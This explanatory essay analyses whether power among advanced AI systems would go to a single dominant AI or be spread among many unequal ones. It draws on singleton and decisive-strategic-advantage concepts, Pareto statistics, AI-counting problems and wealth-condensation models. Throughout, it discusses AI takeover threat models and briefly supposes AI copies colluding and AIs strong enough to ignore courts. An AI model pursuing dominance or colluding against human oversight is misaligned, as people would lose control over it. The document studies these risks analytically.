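# One dominant AI or many unequal ones: how power might be distributed among advanced AI systems

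## What would it mean for one AI, or many, to hold power?

Advanced AI systems may come to control much of the world's wealth, machinery and weapons. People who study this possibility disagree about how evenly power would be divided among the systems. Some expect a single AI to get so far ahead that nobody could stop it, and the future would then go more or less as that AI wanted. Others expect many AIs, some far stronger than others, which would trade, compete and hold each other back much as companies and countries do now. Those who expect many AIs often point out that wealth and military strength differ enormously between people and between states, yet nobody has nearly all of either. That comparison might not hold for AIs, because an AI can run as many copies of itself as its hardware allows and may be able to improve its own design, and many AIs might act together more closely than people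 can.

If one AI is going to control everything, its goals matter more than anything else about it, and there may be no second chance to set them. Property law, alliances and means of defence still matter if there are going to be many. *The polarity problem*, a draft paper, argues that humanity would probably be safer with several superintelligences (AIs far more capable than any human) than with one, because people would be less likely to lose all their power.

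The question predates the AI systems that now make it pressing. Nick Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, wrote up remarks from 2002 about a world with a single decision-maker at the top. In 2008 the economist Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, debated whether one AI project could improve itself so fast that the rest of the world would never catch up. Katja Grace (2014), in *Superintelligence 7*, reports that Hanson saw the dispute as one about "architectural" innovations, meaning design changes with a large effect. He had spent nine years as an AI researcher and had never seen a choice of architecture make a huge difference compared with other reasonable choices. Grace was running an online reading group on Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, which has a chapter on whether a single AI project would get to dictate the future. She published a dissent by Paul Christiano,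 an AI safety researcher, alongside her summary of that chapter. Christiano wrote that new technologies usually spread, and that a small group with better technology still does research more slowly than everyone else put together. He estimated that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need its productivity to jump about 10,000-fold to outcompete the rest of the world, which he thought conceivable but unlikely. By 2025 and 2026 several companies had models of similar strength, and more writers began by assuming that there would be many AIs. They asked who would get to use them, how unequal they would be, and how a court could tell one from another.

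### What power consists of

An AI's power has several parts. Computing power determines how many copies of it can run and how fast. Money lets it buy what it cannot make. Control of physical systems, such as factories, power stations and weapons, lets it act on the world directly, and influence over people lets it act through them. A party's power share is the fraction of all usable resources and coercive capacity that it controls, counting all these parts together.

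Wentworth's *Three Notions of "Power"* uses three people to show that the parts of power do not always go together. Zhu Di, emperor of China from 1402 to 1424, received foreign envoys who made a show of submission, and he often gave them gifts worth more than those they had brought. He had a great deal of authority but, at least in these exchanges, not much bargaining power. Kevin Systrom, a founder of Instagram, had the reverse. He presumably became very rich when Facebook bought the company for a billion dollars in 2012, but he had had only 13 employees to give orders to. Benjamin Jesty, an English dairy farmer, deliberately infected his wife and children with cowpox in 1774 to protect them from smallpox. Louis XV of France, who had far more authority and wealth, died of smallpox the same year.

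Wentworth distinguishes between dominance, bargaining power, and getting what one wants. He argues that bargaining power is close to a single quantity, because with enough traders and goods, everything has a price and everybody has a budget. Practical ability does not reduce to one number in the same way, because knowing how to immunise a child does not help anyone prove a theorem. A share of power is therefore a rough measure, especially when what matters is knowledge that nobody can buy.

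Share of power is still a usable measure, because a holder of one kind of power can often exchange it for another. A speaker on the 80,000 Hours podcast makes this point about wealth, and expects fortunes made from AI to help determine who ends up ahead more generally. One of Wentworth's readers gave the example of a robber using a gun to get money and a customer using money to buy a gun. How well the exchange works depends on who enforces the rules. Wentworth expects advanced AIs to make little use of dominance, which he regards as an evolved way of avoiding damaging fights, but the same reader objected that defence, law and taxation all rest on it. The objection seems right for shares of power. An AI that owned most of the world's money would keep it only while somebody able to use force respected its ownership, and an AI with most of the world's computers would be in a weak position if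 a rival ran the power stations.

Capability, by contrast, is what a system could do if it had the means. An extremely capable system may have very few means of its own, or it may have plenty that different people direct to different ends. Grace imagines an AI program so good that all its copies together outperform the rest of humanity. The program could still fail to dominate anyone, because its copies might work for different parties across society and so would not form what she calls a "strategic unit". She adds that new technologies usually turn out this way. Her other example is writing, which must have looked likely to speed up nearly everything, including further invention. Even so, a lone inventor of writing would probably have been foolish to hoard it in the hope of seizing power.

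### Four claims about the strongest AI

Somebody who predicts that one AI will dominate could mean any of these:

- One AI will have a larger power share than any other party.
- One AI will have more than half of all power.
- One AI will have a decisive strategic advantage.
- One AI will rule as a singleton.

A decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough to let its holder take complete control of the world, or, in Grace's summary of *Superintelligence*, a level of technological and other advantages "sufficient for complete world domination". The EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* entry points out that the lead required depends on the opposition, since a technology that would have conquered the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. The entry also distinguishes domination from destruction, because an AI that could kill everyone with an engineered virus would not necessarily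 be able to govern them or survive their retaliation. A dominant AI is an AI system, or a set of systems acting as one, that could lastingly overpower all other parties combined, so it has a decisive strategic advantage and can expect to keep it.

Bostrom defines a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. A singleton can prevent any internal or external threat to its existence and supremacy, and it can exert effective control over the major features of its domain, including taxation and the allocation of territory. It is therefore an arrangement that already exists, unlike a decisive strategic advantage, which is a position from which someone could take over.

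Each claim can be true while the next one is false. The largest share can be well short of half, as it is among countries and firms today. Hadshar notes in *Extreme power concentration* that no country earns more than a quarter of the world's income and no company earns as much as 1%. An AI with more than half of the power can still lack a decisive advantage. Suppose one AI has a 55% share of power and three rivals have 15% each. If every rival can destroy whatever an attacker hopes to gain, as a state with nuclear weapons can, the leader has no way of taking the rest.

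The usual example of an advantage that did not lead to a singleton is the United States just after 1945, when it alone had atomic bombs. It is doubtful that this advantage was decisive. One member of Grace's reading group thought the Americans could have dominated the world by bombing Soviet cities and building more bombs while the Soviet Union was off balance. Another replied that the Soviet Union had recovered from losing much of its territory, army and industry in 1941 and 1942, and that losing a few cities would not have crippled it. In any case, the United States did not try. According to Dialogue Review's *Superintelligent takeover*, a post-war plan that would have secured American dominance for a generation collapsed when Stalin saw that the Western states could easily outvote his side on the Security Council. Bostrom thinks an AI with such an advantage would be more likely to use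 it to form a singleton, partly because it might not share people's reluctance to stake everything they have on an even chance of doubling it.

The four claims don't have to become true of an AI in order, though. A party can have a decisive advantage with much less than half of the world's resources, if it has the right ones. The member of the reading group who thought that the Americans could have dominated the world also gave the example of Cortés and Pizarro, who each overthrew an empire of millions with a few hundred men. Others answered that disease had greatly weakened the empires and that many local rebels had joined the Spanish. Those are good objections to the idea that the Spanish won by technology alone. They give less support to the idea that a conqueror has to start with more than everybody else, since an AI could find human allies too.

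A singleton could exist without a dominant AI, or without any AI at all. In Bostrom's account, a democratic world republic would qualify, as would a world dictatorship or a self-enforcing moral code that everyone had adopted. The definition in AI Safety Book's *Distribution* is narrower and covers only an AI with decisive and lasting power over all other AIs and humans. Bostrom says that a singleton could contain an enormous variety of independent agents pursuing their own ends, and that a superintelligent machine in that role might be almost undetectable in daily life, enforcing a few background conditions and otherwise leaving people alone. A world full of very unequal AIs could therefore have a single authority over it, and the distribution of wealth among its inhabitants would not reveal this.

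Bostrom does not assume that such an authority would be bad. It could stop arms races and prevent a scramble that would burn up the resources of space. When a single state ruins itself, its neighbours may overtake it or intervene, and some of its people can leave. He worries that a bad singleton would have no neighbours and leave its people nowhere to go.

The alternative is a multipolar outcome, a lasting situation in which several AI systems hold significant power, whether or not they hold equal amounts. LessWrong's *Multipolar Scenarios* entry defines it as a scenario in which no single AI or agent takes over the world, a definition that covers many different worlds. At one extreme is an oligopoly, a handful of AIs that each watch what the others do, and game theory is the natural tool for studying it. At the other is a very large population of AIs in which no single one matters much.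 That world is more like a market or an ecosystem, so economics and evolutionary theory are more useful for studying it. Astral Codex Ten's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* considers both several big AI companies in a stalemate and many smaller institutions with open-source AIs, and says either would make it hard for anyone to assemble a coalition of 51% of powerful actors and overthrow the government. If enough AIs did combine, a multipolar world could stop being one without any single AI growing stronger.

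### What counts as one AI

The discussion so far has assumed that we can tell where one AI ends and the next begins. This is easy with people, because each person has one body, but it quickly gets hard with software. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) illustrates the problem with a story set in 2030. A Claude agent on a phone offers to speed up the user's home internet connection, and the user accepts. The agent makes seventeen copies of itself, which consult a network service based on GPT-7, send small Qwen agents to probe the router and nearby access points, and coordinate with the Alexa that runs the house. Three months later the FBI arrives, because the home network has been using a defence contractor's connection. The Qwen agents no longer exist, and nobody will claim the Claude that approved the route. It is hard to say whether the eighteen Claudes are one AI or eighteen,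 or whether the GPT modules that worked with them belong to the same agent. The story is invented, but swarms of this sort already exist. The model Kimi K2.5, for example, can direct up to 100 sub-agents.

Arbel and Salib, who are law professors, and Goldstein, a philosopher, ask whom to hold liable for what AIs do. They distinguish "thin" identity, which ties an AI's action to some responsible human, from "thick" identity, which sorts AIs into lasting units that each have a coherent set of goals. Thick identity matters more for questions about power. They explain how the number of agents depends on the structure of their goals with an example of identical twins, Anna and Betty, of whom Anna always gets the blame. If Betty cares nothing for Anna, punishing Anna does not deter Betty, so the law has to treat them as two agents. But if each twin is content as long as either of them gets what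 she wants, Anna will happily confess to Betty's crimes and sign over her property to keep it safe, and the law has to treat them as one.

Copies of a model start out the same, but they are not necessarily one agent. A person who wants to climb Kilimanjaro is not satisfied when a friend climbs it, and an AI might likewise want to be the one that helps the user, so another copy's success would not satisfy it. It is also hard in practice to tell which instances count as one agent. An AI can change bit by bit, with new weights (the learned numbers that determine a model's behaviour), new instructions and new memories, until little of the original is left. Its maker may copy the weights alone or the whole conversation along with them. Some instances last for minutes and others for years. Two instances can also behave alike while pursuing different goals, which makes it hard to infer their goals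 by watching them.

Whether one AI or many hold power can depend on the unit being counted. Suppose a world has ten million instances (running copies of AI models), which have equal computing power and budgets and together hold all the power. Seven million run model X, two million run Y and one million run Z. One company makes X and Y, and another makes Z. Fifty thousand customers rent the instances, and the largest, a bank, rents 200,000.

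| What one counts | Number of parties | Largest power share |
|---|---|---|
| Instances | 10,000,000 | 0.00001% |
| Models | 3 | 70% |
| Developers | 2 | 90% |
| Groups with shared goals, if every instance wants what its customer wants | 50,000 | 2% |
| Groups with shared goals, if all copies of X want one thing and the rest follow their customers | one huge group and many small ones | 70% |

This world is perfectly equal when counted by instances and close to a monopoly when counted by developers. The 90% figure matters, though, only if the company can still steer the instances it has rented out, for example by changing their training or switching them off. The count by goals is the relevant one for judging whether one party could overpower all the others, because that depends on which systems would side with each other in a conflict. It is also the hardest count to make. The worlds in the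 last two rows might look identical on an ordinary day, and whether copies would in fact act together is a large, separate question.

Arbel and colleagues want the law to create countable units where it cannot find them. They propose the "algorithmic corporation", or A-corp, a legal entity that identifiable humans own and AIs run. It could hold property, make contracts and be sued, and it could act only through a secure digital certificate. Any AI needs money and computing power, whatever its goals, so the AIs running an A-corp would have good reason to share the certificate only with AIs that have the same goals. A-corps that shared it with the wrong AIs would lose their resources and die out. They argue that each surviving A-corp would eventually behave like a single agent.

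This might work quite well for liability, but it could miscount the parties to a struggle for power. An AI strong enough to ignore the courts would not need a certificate, so it might not be counted at all. Two A-corps whose managers shared a goal would be counted as two parties even though, like Anna and Betty, they were really one.

### Unequal AIs and unequal owners

Inequality among AIs also differs from inequality among the people who own or use them. *Agentic Inequality* (Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues, 2026) deals mainly with inequality among people. It defines agentic inequality as the disparities in power and outcomes that may arise when people and organisations have unequal access to AI agents, or have agents that differ in quality and number.

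Sharp and colleagues divide unequal access to AI agents into three dimensions. Availability is whether someone can use an agent at all. An agent may be on sale and legal in a country but still be out of reach for people who cannot afford it or whose language it handles badly. Quality covers the agent's intelligence, speed, reliability, access to outside tools and disposition. Sharp and colleagues think that intelligence and tool use will probably matter most for inequality, because intelligence determines which valuable tasks an agent can do and tool use determines whether it can act as well as advise. An aggressive disposition may help an agent in a negotiation but hurt it in customer service. Quantity is how many agents someone can run at once. Several modest agents can sometimes beat one better agent, particularly if they differ from each other, but the benefit of adding more may fall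 sharply when the agents are much alike. Someone with a thousand times as many copies of one model may therefore not have a thousand times the power.

Earlier technologies also left some people behind, but Sharp and colleagues see two differences with AI agents. Having many agents is more like directing a workforce than owning a better tool, and agents will bargain and bid against each other directly, so the owner of the weaker one may get the worse deal. Sharp and colleagues do not think wider inequality is inevitable. Cheap and capable agents could give ordinary people the kind of help with forms, prices and legal procedures that only the well-off can pay for now.

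Power can be equal among AIs but unequal among people, or the other way around. *If all invested dollars are managed by agents*, a LessWrong post, describes a future in which everyone has the same powerful AI to invest their money, and the people whose agents happen to pick better ideas in the first few minutes end up with astronomical fortunes. In the reverse case, a singleton of Bostrom's kind could be a machine far stronger than any other, with its goals decided by the people living under it or their elected representatives. Those people might have equal votes even though power among the AIs would be as unequal as it could be.

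Obedience connects the two. Grace describes a company that sells versions of its AI to a wide range of organisations, each modified for the buyer's purposes. She writes that this AI has in some sense taken over the world, yet the agents are acting on behalf of much of society. If the agents stopped serving their buyers and pursued goals of their own, knowing who owned how many of them would no longer tell us much about who had power.

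## Would power among AIs be spread as wealth is among people?

Matthew Barnett, who writes about AI and economics, has turned the comparison between AIs and people into an explicit argument. In an outline that he posted for criticism, he claimed that an AI, or a unified set of AIs, is unlikely to take over the world by violence, at least while most people still think of humans as in charge. Part of his case is that going to war is usually a worse deal than trading, even for the strong. The rest is about the distribution of power, and it goes roughly like this:

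1. Wealth among individuals, power among nations and revenue among businesses all follow something like a Pareto distribution, in which a few members hold much of the total and the largest shares fall off by a power law.
2. In these distributions it is rare for one member to hold more than about 80%.
3. There will be many competing AIs, and power among them will have a similar distribution.
4. We should therefore start by giving a low probability to the claim that one unified AI could easily take over the world.

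Forecasters call this reference class forecasting, which means predicting a new case from what happened in similar cases, before considering what is special about the new one. The result is only a prior, or starting probability, and specific evidence about AI could change it a lot. Barnett expected critics to offer such evidence. They might argue that AIs will merge, side with their own copies, or improve themselves until nobody can catch up, and he replies to each argument separately.

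The third step matters most, and he gives the least support for it. He finds it intuitive that no AI could take over while there are competitors "with comparable power". That is nearly true by definition, since an AI with 80% of all power has no comparable competitors. People who worry about a dominant AI doubt that its competitors will have comparable power. The human figures can ease that doubt only if AIs resemble people, firms or states in the relevant ways.

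### The largest shares today

The second step holds. Credit Suisse and UBS estimated that the world's households owned about $454 trillion at the end of 2022. A person with a trillion dollars would have about 0.2% of that. Walmart's sales in its 2025 financial year were about $681 billion, equal to 0.6% of a year's world output. That figure overstates Walmart's share, because most of the money went to its suppliers. The United States produces roughly a quarter of world output at market exchange rates. Adjusted for differences in prices, China's share is the largest, at a little under a fifth.

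Military strength is more concentrated than income. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimated that the United States accounted for 37% of the world's military spending in 2024, about three times China's share. Russia and the United States together have nearly nine-tenths of all nuclear warheads, and Russia has the slightly larger share, about 45% of the total. Single countries have also had large shares of economic output in the past. The economic historian Angus Maddison estimated that China produced about a third of the world's output in 1820.

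None of these shares is close to 80%, but they range from 0.2% to 45%, so how much of a threat a single AI could pose depends on which of Barnett's own comparisons one picks. An AI with 0.2% of all power could not threaten everyone else by itself, while one with 45% might need only one ally to do so.

The range is partly due to the number of parties. Billions of people share the world's wealth, about 200 states share its territory, and nine states share its nuclear weapons. The rest is due to some distributions being much steeper than others, even when all are roughly Pareto.

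### How unequal a Pareto distribution can be

Suppose we rank the parties from strongest to weakest. In a Pareto distribution, the party of rank r holds a share roughly proportional to 1/r^s, where s is the rank exponent. A higher s means more inequality. If s is 1, the second party has half as much as the first, and the third has a third as much. If s is 2, they have a quarter and a ninth as much.

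To get actual shares, we divide by the sum over all N parties:

share of rank r = (1/r^s) ÷ (1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + … + 1/N^s)

With ten parties and an exponent of 1, the sum is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 and so on down to 1/10, which comes to 2.93. The strongest party therefore holds 1/2.93 of the total, or 34%. The same calculation for other exponents and other numbers of parties gives these shares for the strongest:

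| Rank exponent | 2 parties | 10 parties | 1,000,000 parties |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 59% | 20% | 0.05% |
| 1 | 67% | 34% | 7% |
| 1.5 | 74% | 50% | 38% |
| 2 | 80% | 65% | 61% |
| 2.75 | 87% | 80% | 79% |

Every row is a Pareto distribution. With an exponent of 0.5 and a million parties, the strongest has a negligible share of the power. With an exponent of 2.75, it has about four-fifths, the level Barnett calls rare. So even if we knew that power among AIs would follow a Pareto distribution, we would also need to know the exponent and the number of parties to tell how concentrated it would be.

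The number of parties affects the leader's share much more when the exponent is low than when it is high. If the exponent is 1 or less, the sum in the formula keeps growing as more parties join, and the leader's share shrinks towards zero. If the exponent is above 1, the sum approaches a limit. For an exponent of 2, the limit is about 1.64, so the leader keeps at least about 61% of the total no matter how many weak parties join. In a steep enough distribution, a large number of small, freely available AIs would therefore barely change the biggest one's share, though people sometimes hope they would dilute its power.

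Economists have measured exponents for firms and personal wealth, but they usually report the tail exponent instead of the rank exponent. The tail exponent describes how quickly the number of firms or people above a threshold falls as the threshold rises. If the tail exponent for wealth is 1.5, then about 2.8 (2^1.5) times as many people have at least $10 million as have at least $20 million. The rank exponent is 1 divided by the tail exponent, so a lower tail exponent means more inequality.

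Robert Axtell (2001), in *Zipf Distribution of U.S. Firm Sizes*, used census data on American firms and found a tail exponent of about 1.06 for number of employees, or a rank exponent of 0.94. Xavier Gabaix's survey *Power Laws in Economics and Finance* (2009) gives a tail exponent of around 1.5 for wealth, or a rank exponent of about 0.67. For one of ten parties to hold 80%, the tail exponent would have to be about 0.36. The tail exponents for firms and wealth are both well above that, which is a point in Barnett's favour.

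Military spending falls more steeply with rank. In SIPRI's figures for 2024, the five largest budgets were about $997 billion for the United States, $314 billion for China, $149 billion for Russia, $88 billion for Germany and $86 billion for India. Comparing the first budget with each of the others gives rank exponents between about 1.5 and 1.75. An exponent of 1.5 with 150 states would give the leader 41% of the total, not far from the United States' actual 37%.

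If ten AIs divided power as unequally as military spending is divided among states, the strongest would hold between 50% and 58% of it, more than all the others combined but well below 80%. This is a rough estimate from five numbers, and spending is not the same as power, since a dollar buys more soldiers in India than in the United States. But if only a handful of AIs will be important, and we care about whether one could overpower the rest, states and their armed forces seem a closer comparison than eight billion people and their savings.

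The effective number of parties summarises a distribution of power in a single number, 1 divided by the sum of the squared shares. Political scientists use it to count parties in parliaments where some have hundreds of seats and others have two. Ten equal parties each have a share of 0.1, the squares of those shares add up to 0.1, and the effective number is 10. With ten parties and a rank exponent of 1, it is about 5.5, so power is about as concentrated as it would be among five or six equals. It drops to 2.2 for an exponent of 2 and to 1.5 for 2.75.

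This number is useful for tracking whether power is becoming more concentrated, but it doesn't always show whether anyone could stop the strongest AI, which matters most in a conflict. The effective number is 2 both for two equal rivals and for a world in which one AI has 71% of all power and thousands of tiny ones divide the rest. Each of the equal rivals has an obvious opponent that can stop it, whereas the tiny AIs would have to organise an enormous alliance, and even a perfect one would be outmatched by more than two to one.

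### How rare is rare?

The rank rule gives each party a fixed share, but real parties would not match those shares exactly. Under the rule, the strongest of ten AIs has 34% of the total power. If we instead draw each AI's power independently from a Pareto distribution with a tail exponent of 1, the strongest has more than half of the total in about 30% of draws of ten, and more than 80% in about 7%.

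With a tail exponent of 1, an AI is a quarter as likely to have more than 80% of the total as it is to have more than half. To have more than half, it needs more than all the others together, and to have more than 80%, it needs more than four times as much as they do. Doubling a large amount halves the chance that an AI exceeds it, so quadrupling the amount cuts the chance to a quarter. Both chances fall slowly as more AIs are added. With a hundred AIs, there is about a 16% chance that one has more than half and about a 4% chance that one has more than 80%.

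So if there were only ten parties, a distribution about as unequal as the sizes of American firms would have a 7% chance of giving one of them an 80% share. That chance is low, which fits what Barnett says about priors, but it is higher than the near-zero chance one might infer from the richest person's share of world wealth. The strongest AI is also much more likely to have over half the power than to have 80%, and it might not need 80% to defeat the others.

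The calculation leaves out any influence the AIs have on each other. A strong AI might take resources from weaker ones and grow stronger, making large shares more common than independent draws would suggest. Weak AIs might also ally against a strong one, as states have often done. Processes like these produce the exponents we observe among people, so there is no particular reason to expect the same exponents among AIs unless the same processes are at work.

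### Species, monopolies and empires

A reader of Barnett's outline asked why the power of different biological species should not count as a reference class. That comparison would give a very different answer. The estimates in *The biomass distribution on Earth* (Bar-On, Phillips and Milo, 2018) imply that humans and their livestock make up about 96% of the mass of all mammals. Humans are only about 0.01% of the mass of life on Earth, yet we could exterminate nearly any other large animal. The Neanderthals, probably our closest competitors, died out around 40,000 years ago, although researchers still disagree about how much our ancestors contributed to their extinction.

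One could object that AIs, unlike animals, can make contracts and own property. Barnett made a similar point when another reader asked him about the European conquest of Africa and the Americas. He replied that colonialism was more like a war between independent societies with separate legal systems and little shared history, whereas AIs will probably inherit our institutions. The same reply would apply to species, which share no institutions. It is weaker if one AI becomes so much more capable than the others that keeping its agreements with them is no longer worthwhile.

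A bigger problem with the comparison is that humans dominate other species as a group, while power among humans is spread across billions of people and about 200 states, none of which dominates the planet. If AIs were to humans as humans are to chimpanzees, that would be a good reason to expect AIs as a group to end up with most of the power, but much weaker evidence that one AI would end up with most of the AIs' share. The species comparison supports a single dominant AI only if one AI, together with its copies, is as far above its rivals as we are above other animals, or if all AIs act together in a way that humanity as a whole does not.

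Monopolies also complicate the claim that shares above 80% are rare. Such shares are rare in the world economy as a whole but common in single markets. Standard Oil refined about 90% of American oil around 1880. Google handled nearly 90% of general search queries in the United States in 2020, and almost 95% of those made on mobile devices. The Dutch company ASML makes all of the world's extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines, which chipmakers need for the most advanced chips.

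These companies are small compared with the whole economy because each dominates only one part of it. Being the best at searching the web does not help a company refine oil. A very general AI might be good at both, and at most other work too, so a monopoly in AI could extend to many markets at once. One of Barnett's readers argued that the best model is a natural monopoly. It costs billions of dollars to develop now and might eventually cost trillions, and the reader saw no reason why anybody would pay for the second best. Small, cheap versions could do the easy tasks and pass the hard ones to the full system.

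So far, no single company dominates the market, since several have models of similar strength despite the cost of developing them. Buyers may also want the second-best model because its price is lower or because they don't want to depend on one supplier. Even a large market share is not full power. Standard Oil had no army, and it complied when the Supreme Court ordered its break-up in 1911. A company whose AI also ran much of the country's defences could more easily refuse such an order.

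Empires come closer to what people fear from a dominant AI, because they rest on force. No state has conquered the world, but several have conquered nearly everything within their reach. The Chinese state of Qin defeated its six main rivals between 230 and 221 BC, after more than two centuries in which none of the seven had been able to subdue the others. Rome gained control of the entire Mediterranean coast. AI Impacts' *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* argues that any of the great powers of 1910 could have taken over all of Africa, Asia and South America if the other great powers had not resisted, and that the same was true forty years earlier and forty years later.

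On that account, a group of states with similar technology kept any one power from conquering the world, but peoples outside the group had little protection. The essay also claims that a power 30 years ahead of the others could have taken everything. This is speculative, since nobody had such a lead, but it fits how the great powers treated places that were behind them. The account also gives Barnett's side a reason for optimism, as long as several AIs stay close in capability.

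It is hard to say whether to think of AIs as competing in a region or in the whole world. Distance limited earlier empires. An order from Rome could take weeks to reach a frontier, and a governor might rebel before the next one arrived. An AI can send a message to its copies on the other side of the planet in a fraction of a second, so the whole world may be within its reach, as the other warring states were within Qin's. Winning does not guarantee lasting power, however. The Qin dynasty collapsed in 206 BC, fifteen years after its final victory, though the Han dynasty soon reunited most of its territory.

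Statistically, the history of the world is also only one case. Measuring the distribution of wealth every year for a century does not give us a hundred independent tests of whether somebody could take everything, because each year's fortunes grow out of the last year's. Regional empires provide more cases, and in those, one party quite often won.

### Countries with AIs and AIs as parties

Both Barnett's comparison and the historical ones can mix up two kinds of concentration. During the industrial revolution, some countries became far stronger than others. If that happens again with AI, power will be concentrated among countries, but not necessarily among AI systems.

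A participant in another online discussion explained the difference with two scenarios. In the first, each country has at most a couple of AI systems, and one country's systems are much better than anyone else's. In the second, every country's economy runs on many systems with a range of abilities, and one country's are better on average. The industrial revolution looks more like the second scenario. In that scenario, countries would probably want to trade and negotiate, though they might also try to conquer each other, and the systems in a conquered country would keep some influence.

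The participant thought a world with only a couple of AI systems per country would be hard to reach unless AI progress made a sudden jump. Systems would have to be so expensive to run that only a few very rich organisations could have one. The trend in machine learning has been the opposite, because a model is hard to train but easy to copy and distribute, unlike a nuclear weapon, which has to be built again each time.

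Another participant replied that most computing power goes into running models, not training them, so the cost of using AI widely is not trivial. This participant would also count many copies of an AI as one distributed agent if the AI has goals of its own. A country could then have millions of AIs at work but only a couple of separate AI agents. Barnett doubts that copies would automatically unite, and he expects different training to make AIs diverse in any case.

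The largest share of power therefore depends on whether one counts single instances or groups of copies, as in the earlier example of the ten million rented instances. Wealth figures rarely have this problem, because two rich people who agree with each other are still counted separately. States are in between, since they can form alliances, but the members usually have their own interests and the means to leave.

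### Revolutions, and how long to wait

Barnett still considers an AI takeover somewhat plausible because there have been revolutions, which he thinks are a reasonable reference class. Revolutionaries often start with a modest share of a country's power. The Bolsheviks won only about a quarter of the votes in the Russian election of November 1917, but they had already seized the capital, and they kept control of the state. They took over an existing government and its resources without first accumulating 80% of everything, though they took over only one country, not the world. An AI's success at doing the same might depend on how much it could capture in a short time, and its share of power beforehand would be a poor guide to that.

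With so many comparisons available, people can easily pick one that supports what they already believe. A reader complained that the debate had suffered from "reference class tennis", with people using analogies and calling them reference classes, and asked Barnett for a realistic story in which no AI ever gains a decisive advantage. The request seems fair, because anyone writing a detailed scenario would have to specify how many AIs there are, what each controls and why the leader's gains stop, none of which is settled by calling the distribution "Pareto".

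Even if we agreed on the comparison, we would have to decide what period the forecast should cover. Barnett put the chance of a catastrophic AI takeover within the next 50 years at perhaps 10%, and thought it might be significantly more likely in the very long run. Several readers asked what kind of years he meant. If AIs think and act many times faster than people, 50 calendar years could contain as many decisions, quarrels and coups as thousands of years of human history.

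Barnett answered that calendar time might be the better measure. He recalled that someone had studied a dataset of wars and found little evidence that they became more frequent as economies grew, even though larger economies make more decisions each year. He also doubted that AIs would think much faster than people, because speed trades off against quality. Many users preferred GPT-4 to GPT-3.5 even though it produced text more slowly. His critic replied that economic growth had never made anyone think ten times faster, and expected the speed of thought to rise by closer to a thousand times, so we could not learn much from past wars.

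The critic seems right that the historical record cannot settle this, although wars also depend on factories and transport, which may not speed up as much as thinking does. The choice of time scale can make a very large difference to a forecast. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of one party taking over the world were 1% in each century of human history. The chance would then be about 0.5% over 50 calendar years and about 40% over 5,000 years.

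## What keeps human power from collecting in one place, and would it restrain AIs?

Barnett's comparison is only as good as the match between the processes that distribute power among people and those that would distribute it among AIs. Among people, much of the process is compounding luck. A fortune or a firm tends to grow or shrink by a percentage of its size, so a big one gains or loses more than a small one. This kind of growth can produce a stable Pareto distribution or leave one holder with nearly everything, depending on whether something keeps raising small holdings or reducing large ones.

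### How luck makes a power law

Imagine a country where each person's wealth has a one-in-three chance of doubling each decade and otherwise halves. Nobody can fall below $10,000, perhaps because wages or welfare stop them. After a while the number of people at each level of wealth stops changing, so as many people rise from $10,000 to $20,000 as drop back. A third of the people at the lower level rise and two-thirds of those at the upper level drop back, so the upper level must have half as many people. Each further doubling of wealth halves the number of people again. The result is a Pareto distribution with a tail exponent of 1, much like the one Axtell found for American firms, although nobody in this country is better at making money than anyone else.

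Without the floor, the distribution never settles. Fortunes keep spreading out, and in a group of fixed size the richest member tends to end up with nearly all the wealth. A run of luck may make someone else the richest, but one member will still hold nearly everything.

Bouchaud and Mézard (2000), in *Wealth condensation in a simple model of economy*, used trade instead of a floor. In their model everyone's wealth goes up and down at random, and everyone also spends part of it on what others sell. Rich people spend more than they earn from sales and poor people earn more than they spend, so trade pulls both towards the average. If everybody trades equally with everybody else, the tail exponent is

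tail exponent = 1 + J/σ²

where J is the fraction of their wealth that people exchange each year and σ measures how much investment luck varies. With σ at 10% and J at 1%, the exponent is 2. If luck varies twice as much, the exponent falls to 1.25, which means more inequality.

This exponent is always above 1, so in a large population nobody holds more than a tiny share. But when Bouchaud and Mézard simulated people who each traded with only about four others, the exponent fell below 1 once J was less than about 0.3 times σ². A few people then owned a large part of all wealth, no matter how big the population was. They call this wealth condensation. In that case, the sum of the squared shares, which we used to calculate the effective number of parties, averages 1 minus the exponent. With an exponent of 0.5 the average is 0.5, so even a population of millions is about as concentrated as one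 with two equal parties.

*Wealth Condensation in Pareto Macro-Economies* comes closer to describing one dominant holder rather than a few large ones. In its model, the total amount of wealth is fixed, and if average wealth per person is above a certain level, a single holder can end up with a large part of the total. A fixed total is a poor description of a growing economy, but it might suit a contest for land or sunlight.

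In Bouchaud and Mézard's model, less trade means more inequality. The same might be true of AIs if they behaved at all like the traders in these models, and an AI whose copies could do nearly everything it needed would have less reason to trade with other AIs.

### The yard-sale model

The yard-sale model shows what happens without any restraint. It is named for the way people at yard sales often pay a little too much or too little. Suppose A and B start with $100 each. In each deal, they flip a fair coin, and the loser pays the winner an amount equal to 20% of the poorer one's wealth.

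| Deal | Winner | Amount | A has | B has |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | | $100.00 | $100.00 |
| 1 | A | $20.00 | $120.00 | $80.00 |
| 2 | B | $16.00 | $104.00 | $96.00 |
| 3 | A | $19.20 | $123.20 | $76.80 |
| 4 | B | $15.36 | $107.84 | $92.16 |

Each has won twice, but B is down nearly $8 because B lost 20% of $100 and then won back only 20% of $80. If they keep alternating wins, B will have about $66 after 20 deals and $13 after 100.

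Each deal is fair, since on average B has as much money after the next flip as before it. But in the long run, one of the two traders ends up with almost all the money. Each trader's chance of being the winner equals their current share, so after the first deal A has 60% of the money and a 60% chance of eventually getting the rest. With a thousand traders, one would still end up with almost everything, but it would take longer.

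*Nonequilibrium Thermodynamics of Wealth Condensation* describes a model economy that passes through Pareto distributions on its way to condensation, so someone who looked at it halfway through might see nothing alarming. The distribution of income in the model lags behind that of wealth, so it doesn't give adequate warning either. This weakens Barnett's argument a little, because we could not tell from a Pareto distribution among AIs in a single year whether concentration had stopped.

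### Why fortunes stop growing

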